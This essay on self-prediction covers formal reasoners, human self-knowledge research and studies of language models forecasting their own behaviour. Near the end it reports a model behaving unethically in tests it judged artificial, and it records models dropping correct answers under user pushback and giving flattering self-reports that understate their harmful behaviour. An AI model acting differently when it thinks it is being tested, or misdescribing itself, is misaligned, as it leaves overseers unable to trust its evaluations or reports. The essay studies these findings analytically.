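### Comparing the constructions

The table leaves out the original AIXI, which doesn't predict its own actions. "With an oracle" means that a program with a reflective oracle could compute the result, but an ordinary program can only approach it in the limit.

| Construction | Computable? | What it gets right about itself | Speed | Does it model its own learning? |
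|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective oracle | In the limit, if suitably chosen | Probabilities, but not individual outcomes | Doesn't learn | Doesn't learn |
| Kusum's predictor | With an oracle | Long-run frequencies, for any sequence | Total error has a limit for computable rules | Its hypotheses can use its own forecasts |
| Logical inductor | Yes, but impractically slow | Its own probabilities, to within a shrinking margin | No useful limit | It predicts its own later probabilities |
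| Self-AIXI | With an oracle | The actions it actually takes, in the long run | No useful limit | Only through its effect on its actions |
| Embedded agent | With an oracle | Its actual actions and percepts, in the long run | No useful limit | Yes, as part of each hypothesis |

Only the logical inductor is a program that could be run, and it would be far too slow to be useful. The reasoners that use oracles have stronger guarantees partly because the oracle solves the hardest part of the problem for them. When Self-AIXI consults a reflective oracle about its own policy, the oracle has already found a fixed point, whereas the logical inductor has to calculate new prices every day.

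The slow convergence also makes it hard to apply these results to people. The woman with the persistent relatives may face a third request only a few dozen times in her life. A reasoner that satisfied all these theorems could still be wrong about itself each time.

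## How self-knowledge changes people

The woman with the persistent relatives is more likely to learn about herself by naming a feeling, making up her mind, or hearing what other people call her, since she can't learn from an endless series of similar cases as a logical inductor does. Charles Taylor, Richard Moran and Ian Hacking have each argued that one of these can change what a person is trying to know. Psychologists have tested the narrower claim that people behave differently after predicting what they will do.

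### Feelings, beliefs and labels

Taylor argued in *Self-Interpreting Animals* (1985) that some feelings are partly made up of how people interpret them. Suppose Ana has felt uneasy around a colleague for weeks. If she decides she resents him for taking credit for her work, she starts to remember other slights and to want an apology. If she decides she envies him, she may feel ashamed and not want an apology. On Taylor's view, seeing herself as wronged is part of what makes her feeling resentment, so her interpretation does more than label a feeling that was already complete.

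If so, it is hard to see how she could be wrong about what she feels, yet people often are. Ana's friends may notice her resentment of the colleague long before she does. Taylor accepted that people misread their feelings, and claimed only that the interpretation is part of the feeling. But this is hard to distinguish from the simpler claim that interpreting a feeling *causes* it to change, as a friend's remark might. On either view, Ana may slightly change the feeling by naming it. A toothache, by contrast, is a pain whether or not she has any opinion about it, though her expectations may make it hurt more or less.

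Moran claims in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that we often answer the question "What do I believe?" by making up our minds. If Ana is asked whether she believes it is raining, she may look out of the window and form the belief only as she answers. Moran contrasts this with someone who knows only from therapy that she is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her. She accepts the therapist's evidence, but when she thinks about the death, she finds no reason for anger.

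*The Opacity of Mind and Experiments on Intuition, Meditation, and Free Will* (Rimkevičius, 2019) defends a rival theory by the philosopher Peter Carruthers. According to this theory, people learn about their own judgements and decisions by interpreting what they perceive, including their own inner speech, with the same mental faculty they use to understand other people. If Ana hears herself think "men and women make equally good engineers", she takes this as evidence that she believes it. She could be wrong, and go on favouring men when she hires. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about the theory, but the example is a problem for Moran even if the theory is false, because making up one's mind doesn't guarantee that one will act accordingly.

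Moran's account fits resolve best. When Ana resolves to refuse next time, she may not have had an earlier resolve to be wrong about. The account doesn't fit habits or reaction times, because a person can't find out how often she has given in by deciding, and nobody can decide to have a reaction time of a tenth of a second.

In *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds* (1995), Hacking argued that people change in response to how others classify them, and that experts may then have to revise the classification to fit. His best-known example is multiple personality, a rare diagnosis that became common in North America in the 1970s and 1980s, while patients were learning from doctors, books and television how people with the condition behaved. Shyness could work in a similar way. A girl whose teachers call her shy may stop answering questions in class and get less practice at speaking, which makes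 the label truer. Or she may hate the label and force herself to speak. Hacking's account allows for both outcomes and doesn't predict which will happen.

The main difficulty is finding evidence, because diagnoses would also rise if doctors got better at recognising a condition that had always been common, and a history of the diagnosis can't easily separate this explanation from Hacking's. Dasha Sandra and colleagues, who study attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), report growing evidence that mental health awareness campaigns lead some people to diagnose themselves unnecessarily and, for some disorders, make symptoms worse. They connect this with the *nocebo effect*, in which expecting a symptom helps to produce it or leads people to misread ordinary experiences as symptoms. Only worse symptoms would support Hacking directly, because a false self-diagnosis changes what people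 believe about themselves but not necessarily anything else about them.

### Sherman's three requests

In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman published three experiments on people's predictions of their own behaviour. In each, he asked some people to predict whether they would agree to a request, and later had someone make the request. Other people received the request without first making a prediction, which showed what the first group would probably have done without predicting.

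*反応性の問題と予測妥当性の自己発生* (Yamaguchi, 2007), a paper on how measuring intentions affects behaviour, describes two of the experiments in detail. In one, the request was to write an essay in favour of banning visits from the opposite sex in student dormitories, whatever the writer's own opinion. Seventeen women students predicted whether they would do it, and another 21 were told only that they might be asked. Two weeks later, a different experimenter, who pretended to have no connection with the first, asked all 21 and 15 of the 17.

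In the other, Sherman's team telephoned people chosen at random from a city's phone book. The request was to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. Forty-six people first predicted how they would answer, and 45 of them received the real request three days later. Another 46 received the request with no earlier call. In the remaining experiment, the request was to sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone. *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy* (Spangenberg and Greenwald, 1999) reports the results of all three.

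| Request | People who received it | Predicted they would agree | Agreed after predicting | Agreed without predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the essay | 36 | 29% | 33% | 67% |
| Sing the anthem | 52 | 44% | 42% | 68% |
| Collect for charity | 91 | 48% | 31% | 4% |

People's predictions of their own behavior were far from what others did without being asked to predict. But those who made a prediction then behaved more as they had predicted. Predicting made them less likely to write the essay or sing the anthem, and more likely to collect money for charity. Sherman called these prediction errors *self-erasing*. The group forecasts for the essay and the anthem were close to fixed points, meaning they nearly matched what people did after predicting, while the charity forecast was still too high.

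Yamaguchi shows that people's predictions about whether they would write the essay were accurate largely because they had been asked to make them. All four who said they would write it agreed to, and ten of the eleven who said they wouldn't refused, so only one of the fifteen was wrong. If predicting had made no difference, about 29 per cent would have forecast that they would agree and 67 per cent would have agreed, so at least 37 per cent would have been wrong. A researcher who saw only the people who made predictions would miss this effect and conclude that they knew themselves very well.

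These predictions are at least partly self-fulfilling, and so the opposite of anti-inductive. But it isn't clear that the predictions themselves changed what people did. Sherman chose who would make a prediction but didn't choose what they predicted, so being asked the question may have been enough. He thought that predicting an act leads people to imagine it, and that the image comes back when they have a chance to act. Alternatively, the question may remind people how they think they ought to behave. Spangenberg and Greenwald point out that in all three experiments, people moved towards the more respectable choice, which was to help a charity, to refuse to argue for an opinion they didn't hold, or to avoid making a fool of themselves. We therefore can't tell from the results whether people were influenced by their predictions or by their sense of how they ought to behave.

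### Larger studies and smaller effects

Elections let researchers test the effect outside the laboratory, using official records of who had voted. For *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (1987), Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues telephoned 60 students at Ohio State University the day before the 1984 presidential election. They asked 32 of them to predict whether they would vote, and all said yes. About 87 per cent of this group voted, compared with about 62 per cent of the others, excluding four students whose claims to have voted elsewhere could not be checked. A companion experiment on registering to vote found a smaller difference, 21 per cent against 9, which could easily have been due to chance. Spangenberg and Greenwald reported a later study of 1,139 people in Seattle, where turnout was 86 per cent among those who had made a prediction and 87 per cent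 among those who hadn't. With turnout so high, there was little room for it to rise.

Psychologists now call this the *question–behaviour effect*. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests involving about 55,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.30). By a standard conversion, an effect of this size would raise the proportion of people who do something from 50 per cent to about 61 per cent.

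That figure is probably too high. Small studies with large effects were overrepresented, as would happen if researchers and journals left small studies with disappointing results unpublished. Wood and colleagues used a statistical method to estimate and add the results that seemed to be missing. It added 18 studies and lowered the average effect to 0.15, enough to raise a rate of 50 per cent to about 57.

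*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) found an average effect of only 0.06 across 43 randomised trials with more than 100,000 people, which would raise a rate of 50 per cent to about 53. It also found signs of publication bias. In the six trials whose researchers had published their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favourable results, the average effect was −0.02 (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.04), compared with 0.09 in the other 37.

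The effect may still be real despite those six trials. At least five of them used questionnaires, whereas Sherman's participants had to tell another person what they would do. Yamaguchi asked students whether they would attend the next week's class, and found self-erasing errors when an interviewer asked them but not when they filled in a form. Yet the seven interview studies in Miles and colleagues' analysis had an average effect of just 0.02. It seems most likely that asking people to predict their behaviour changes it in some circumstances, but usually by much less than in Sherman's small experiments.

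Researchers also disagree about why the question-behaviour effect happens. Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues note in *A meta-analytic synthesis of the question-behavior effect* that there are many competing explanations, and Wood and colleagues found little support for any of the four they examined. Wood and colleagues found a larger average effect when people were asked to predict what they would do (0.29) than when they were asked what they intended to do (0.12). This is a problem for the view that intentions are predictions, although different studies asked about different kinds of behaviour, so the wording may not be the reason for the difference.

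Spangenberg and Greenwald suggested that people's predictions about themselves have the most influence when they have no clear record to go on. In a 1987 primary election, asking people whether they would vote reliably raised turnout only among those who had voted fairly often in the past. Three-quarters of those who seldom voted said they would vote, but few did, and they may have known they wouldn't. The idea fits Moran's view, since someone with no record has more left to decide. But the result came from a group of only 100 voters, and Wood and colleagues found no reliable link between people's experience of an act and the size of the effect.

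### Forecasts that leave behaviour alone

Even when asking people to predict their behaviour changes it, most of them may still predict wrongly. In an experiment that Spangenberg and Greenwald describe, health club members who hadn't visited for at least a month predicted whether they would go in the next week. Sixty-one per cent said they would, and 14 per cent went, compared with 7 per cent of members who had made no prediction. *Unacquainted callers can predict which citizens will vote* (Rogers, ten Brinke and Carney, 2016) found that most people who said they would vote didn't, and that campaign callers who had never met them could to some extent tell which ones would. Like the contrary man's sister, the callers knew something about these people that their own forecasts left out.

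People can fail to correct their forecasts even after being wrong a few times. One example is the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to expect a task to go better or faster than similar tasks have gone before. Buehler et al. (1994) found that people often know their predictions are usually unrealistic, yet remain optimistic about the next task. They keep their general view of themselves separate from what they expect this time.

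Ana may truthfully say, "My reports always take longer than I think," and still promise the next one by Friday in the same conversation. Learning about this pattern has neither ended it nor made it stronger. Her general belief doesn't affect her forecast for a particular report, so it can stay true for years without helping her.

People aren't always this optimistic. Armor and Sackett, in *Accuracy, Error, and Bias in Predictions for Real Versus Hypothetical Events*, asked people to predict how well they would do on various tasks. Those who didn't expect to do the task overestimated their performance, often by a lot, and their predictions didn't correlate with how well they did. Those who expected to do it made very accurate predictions. This may help explain why the errors in Sherman's experiments were so large, since people there were predicting their answer to a request they had little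 reason to expect.

### Explaining away a wrong forecast

People who do notice that they have mispredicted themselves may still blame the wrong thing. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2024) presents an economic model of someone who stubbornly believes that his motives are better than they are. Each time he acts, he has some momentary reason. Later he remembers the act but not the reason, so he infers the reason from the act, assuming that he had the motives he believes he has.

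In a simplified example, a smoker decides how many cigarettes to smoke each day by taking the appeal of smoking and subtracting some of the harm. The appeal is the average of how tempting smoking seems that day and how enjoyable he believes it generally is. Both are 10, apart from daily ups and downs, and the harm is also 10. He believes that he counts 80 per cent of the harm, but when he is about to light up, he counts only 50 per cent.

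1. He expects to smoke 10 − 8 = 2 cigarettes a day, but smokes 10 − 5 = 5.
2. He remembers smoking 5 and assumes that he subtracted 8, so he infers that the appeal was 13. As he believes that smoking is generally worth 10, it must have seemed worth 16 on the day to bring the average up to 13.
3. After many such days, he concludes that smoking is generally worth 16 to him.
4. The appeal is now the average of 10 and 16, which is 13. He subtracts 5, as he always did, and smokes 8 a day.
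5. He also *expects* to smoke 8, because he thinks that smoking is worth 16 and that he will subtract 8. His forecast is correct, so he sees no reason to change his mind.

Heidhues and colleagues call a stable belief of this kind a *self-observation equilibrium*. The smoker has reached one, but he is still wrong about why he smokes. If he had known from the start that he counted only half the harm, he would have smoked 5 a day, and if he had been as far-sighted as he thinks he is, he would have smoked 2. Trying to learn from his mistake has moved him further from how he wants to behave.

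A correct self-prediction is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge. A better test is whether the person can predict how he will respond when circumstances change. If the harm rises from 10 to 12, the smoker expects to cut down from 8 cigarettes to 6.4, but he cuts down only to 7. Heidhues and colleagues argue that experienced payday-loan borrowers behave similarly, because a 2022 study by Allcott and others found that these borrowers misjudged how they would respond to new incentives. The evidence for the model is otherwise mostly indirect. Its conclusion that a flattering self-image always does harm holds only for decisions in which what the person learns about the long run and what he learns about the present moment push his choice in the same direction.

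### Looking for forecasts that defeat themselves

Heidhues and colleagues call their smoker's mistake self-defeating in the sense that it leaves him worse off by his own standards, but his forecast eventually comes true. Forecasts that defeat themselves, like that of the woman who expected to give in and therefore didn't, are much harder to find in these studies.

A fundraising experiment described by Spangenberg and Greenwald comes fairly close. A university caller asked former students to predict whether they would pledge a donation. The researchers suspected that many saw the question as an attempt to manipulate them, and resisted. But 46 per cent of those who were asked later pledged, the same proportion as among those who made no prediction, so at most resistance cancelled out the usual effect. For risky or disapproved behaviour such as drug use, Wood and colleagues found an average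 effect of −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.13, so they could not tell whether asking made any difference. They also cite a study in which asking people about a behaviour they had negative attitudes towards made them less likely to do it. Those people were presumably not predicting that they would do it, so this looks like another case of behaviour moving towards a person's existing view.

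An average can hide opposite reactions. If a question makes half the group ten percentage points more likely to act and the other half ten points less likely, the average effect is zero. Some participants in these studies may therefore have been like the contrary man, but nobody could identify them from the averages.

We also learn little from these experiments about what happens when people learn an unwelcome truth, because the participants made their own forecasts and most were flattering. The woman's discovery that she always gives in was accurate but unwelcome. To test a case like hers, researchers could take students who usually hand in work late, tell a randomly chosen half how late their records suggest the next essay will be, and compare the two halves. If the students who heard the forecast were more punctual, the forecast would have been self-defeating.

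That result would be compatible with Sherman's. A student who wants to be punctual has a reason to make the forecast "I will be on time" come true and to keep "I will be late" from coming true. Whether a forecast comes true may then depend more on whether she likes it than on whether she believes it.

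## Language models that predict their own behaviour

A *language model*, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a program that has learnt from a vast amount of text to predict the next word. Researchers can ask a model in one conversation what it would do, and see in another what it does. Unlike the people in Sherman's experiments, the model remembers nothing of the first conversation. Researchers can also copy the model, which they can't do with a person, then train the copy further and ask it the same question.

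Since the forecast and the act happen in separate conversations, the forecast can't influence the act it predicts. A correct forecast could still have several explanations. The model may have *privileged access*, which *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) treats as a model's ability to report on its own state better than another model could with the same external information. It may instead have a good general theory of how models like it behave. Or training it to predict itself may have changed its behaviour to fit the predictions.

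### Predicting an answer before giving it

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model had to predict the second letter of its answer if it were asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. If the model normally answers "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". Had the researchers asked for the whole answer, the model could have ignored the hypothetical and continued the list. Models were also asked whether their next number would be even, or whether they would choose the option that made more money. They had to predict without writing out any reasoning.

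The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all now old. At first they predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then trained each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of task left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent, and Llama's from 26.4 to 48.5 per cent.

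To test for privileged access, they also trained each model to predict another's behaviour. GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time, compared with Llama's 48.5 per cent for itself. Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 per cent of the time, compared with GPT-4o's 49.4 per cent for itself. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the gap can't be due to one model being more capable. More training examples didn't close the gap. However, GPT-3.5's advantage over other models in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

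Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no hypothetical questions. On prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. The predictions had partly followed the change, though many matched neither behaviour. Models trained on more of these answers lost the ability to predict themselves.

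Even after training, most models couldn't predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, the length of an answer, or whether a film review would be favourable. They also did badly at predicting whether a user's "Are you sure?" would change their answer. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out its answer internally and then reads off the letter it was asked to predict, which is feasible for a word or two but not for a story. If so, the model predicts its answer by doing most of the computation needed to give it.

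### Access or resemblance

A woman might predict her identical twin well by asking what she herself would do, without any special access to her sister's mind. Llama and GPT-4o might likewise each have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour without special access to their own workings, since each model resembles itself more than it resembles the other. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) compared models' judgements about language with the probabilities the models assign to words and sentences. They found no advantage for a model's judgements about itself beyond what this resemblance would explain.

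In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) accepts that a model predicts its own behaviour better than others do, and attributes this to the model's access to its own learnt concepts. But Lindsey doesn't think the results show that a model observes its own processing.

Later results also conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations of its answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even when those models were stronger. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on claims about how each would behave. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

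One experiment does rule out a general theory of models as the explanation for their self-reports. Researchers trained models to make choices using random weights for the features of each option, then asked them how heavily they had weighed each feature. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 between the models' answers and the real weights, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Models without this training couldn't guess the weights. But the training may also have stored a fact such as "I care a lot about price", which the model could then recall without observing how it chooses.

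Models are much worse at predicting how they tend to behave across many situations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) gave twelve models nine tests, including one of how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The models' predictions of their own rates had an average correlation of 0.04 with their real rates when they saw only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. The same models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their real rates at least as well, at 0.28, and *other* models' predictions about themselves matched them better still, at 0.35.

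The models' predictions therefore seem to reflect some knowledge of AI systems in general but little of the models themselves. Asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general mostly made the answers more flattering. When the models predicted from descriptions, they forecast harmful behaviour at a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Newer and larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at describing themselves.

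Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training from *Looking Inward* on newer models. The table shows how well each model predicted single answers and how closely its reports of its general tendencies matched its behaviour.

| Model | Single answers, before and after training | Tendencies (correlation), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
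| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

All four models got better at predicting single answers, but none got much better at predicting its own tendencies. A person might know what she would say to a particular request without knowing how often she gives in. These figures show that the training works, but they don't test privileged access because they don't include a second model trained on the same answers.

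### When training moves the target

Training a model to predict itself changes the same network that produces its behaviour. A model could therefore score better because its behaviour has become easier to predict. In the experiment with the altered GPT-4o, Binder and colleagues checked for this by choosing test prompts on which guessing the most common answer would work equally well before and after the change. The model's predictions still matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour, by 36.3 per cent to 21.3 per cent.

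In another experiment, Blandfort and Pawar found that this explanation accounted for much of the improvement. They trained Llama on records of how often it agreed with various kinds of question. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour then rose by 0.22. But the correlation between its behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, which they could calculate without asking Llama anything, also rose by 0.13, so more than half of the gain came from Llama behaving more like other models.

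Some researchers call training a language model to predict its own behaviour a fixed-point problem. They record what the model does and train it on the record, but the training changes what the model does, so the record goes out of date. They could keep making new records and retraining until the model's behaviour matched the latest record.

Blandfort and Pawar ran one round. Gemma's behaviour hardly changed, and its predictions fitted its old and new behaviour about equally well (correlations of 0.94 and 0.95). Llama's behaviour changed about five times as much. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that Llama's predictions partly described its old behaviour, but their published figures, as labelled, don't support this. Llama's predictions fitted its new behaviour better than the old behaviour in its training records (0.93 against 0.74). The predictions of a third model, Qwen2.5-72B, fitted its old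 behaviour better (0.95 against 0.85).

A model's explanations of its own behaviour can keep up with changes that its training data leave out. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and trained it to explain whether and how its answer would change without the hint. The explanations it was trained on all described its behaviour before training. The researchers also penalised changes in its answers, but the answers still changed somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time. Without the penalty, its behaviour changed much more, and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

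Guo and colleagues also tested whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B on correct explanations of the altered model's behaviour. The copy was correct 78.5 per cent of the time, while the altered model explained itself correctly about 88 per cent of the time without having been trained on explanations of its new behaviour. Because the copy started as the same network, this result is also the best reply so far to the objection about resemblance.

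When the researchers changed the model's internal activity in ways that altered its answer, its explanation usually shifted in the same direction. This suggests that some of the same internal processes produce both. However, the result covers only a few narrow tasks, and the researchers report some evidence against their own account of when the effect occurs.

### Behaviour that follows the self-description

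A model might also come to behave as it describes itself. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a method that trains a model so that its descriptions of its own behaviour, such as refusing certain requests, match what it does in a separate conversation. A match alone doesn't show whether the description or the behaviour has changed. If a model says that it refuses certain requests and only then starts to refuse them, its description has become true, but it wasn't knowledge when the model first gave it.

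*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a self-description affects behaviour. The researchers trained models on reactions that fit beliefs such as "I am worthless" or "I am worthy", in conversations where the model played an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. The beliefs persisted, though more weakly, when the models went back to being ordinary assistants. In four sets of models, those with the "worthless" belief were 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own than those with the "worthy" belief. The "worthless" models were also more likely to stop after hearing that an answer was wrong.

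This resembles the case of the man who takes "I always give in" as a verdict on his character. But the training used reactions, so it may have taught the models a submissive manner directly, and the stated belief may be a by-product. A cleaner test of a model's response function would give the model its own forecast just before it acts, then compare its behaviour with that of a copy that hadn't seen the forecast.

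Simpler networks show that self-modelling can change a system that has no beliefs about its character at all. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, classify photographs or judge film reviews, and at the same time to predict some of their own internal activity. The training reduced the total

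L = w₁L₁ + (w₂/n)(â − a)²,

where L₁ measures mistakes on the main task, a is the activity of n internal units, â is the network's prediction of it, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each part matters. The network can reduce the second part by improving â, but also by changing a into something easier to predict.

The networks became simpler on both measures, the spread of the connection strengths in the final layer and an estimate of how many parameters the network effectively uses. The second measure generally fell further as self-prediction was given more weight. Accuracy on the main task mostly changed little, though the smallest digit networks broke down when self-prediction was given too much weight. The comparison networks had no second task, so the experiment doesn't show whether a different extra task would have had the same effect.

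A network that learns to predict itself becomes more predictable, which is the opposite of an anti-inductive pattern. Its training rewards it for becoming more predictable, whereas the contrary man prefers to prove his forecasts wrong.

### Are language models self-predictors by nature?

Some writers on AI safety argued in 2026 that self-prediction is more than a skill researchers can train into language models. In their view, a language model is a predictor whose outputs affect the world, and its actions are self-fulfilling predictions, much as in FixDT and Velleman's account of intention. They add that a language model that deals with people has to represent what they expect of it, and so needs a model of itself.

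As evidence, they point to tests in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro noted that a scenario was artificial and behaved unethically anyway. Its behaviour seemed to depend on whether it took the scenario for a puzzle or a trap. They argue that it did whatever best fitted the story it thought it was in. But a system with fixed goals would also act differently in a game and in a trap, so this evidence is consistent with both views.

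The argument is true for single words, but it proves little. If a model gives a word a probability of 0.7 and samples its next word from its own probabilities, it will produce that word 70 per cent of the time. Its response function is b(p) = p, so every probability is a fixed point, and the model's probabilities for its next word would be correct even if it had no other self-knowledge. Developers also train models by rewarding outputs they approve of, and after that the probabilities are harder to regard as forecasts of anything except the model's own output.

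The theory also has trouble explaining long-term goals. An athlete may train for years to win an Olympic medal that she doesn't expect to win, so her goal isn't a prediction. The theory's supporters acknowledge this, and suggest that a goal may be a stubborn bias towards a belief, which other beliefs then adjust to fit. They don't yet have a mathematical model of how this would work.

The weak correlations that Blandfort and Pawar found are another difficulty for the theory, since one might expect a natural self-predictor to describe its own tendencies better. Supporters could reply that a model can't put into words the predictions that guide its behaviour. If so, researchers can't test the theory by asking the model about itself, and would have to look for the predictions in its internal activity.
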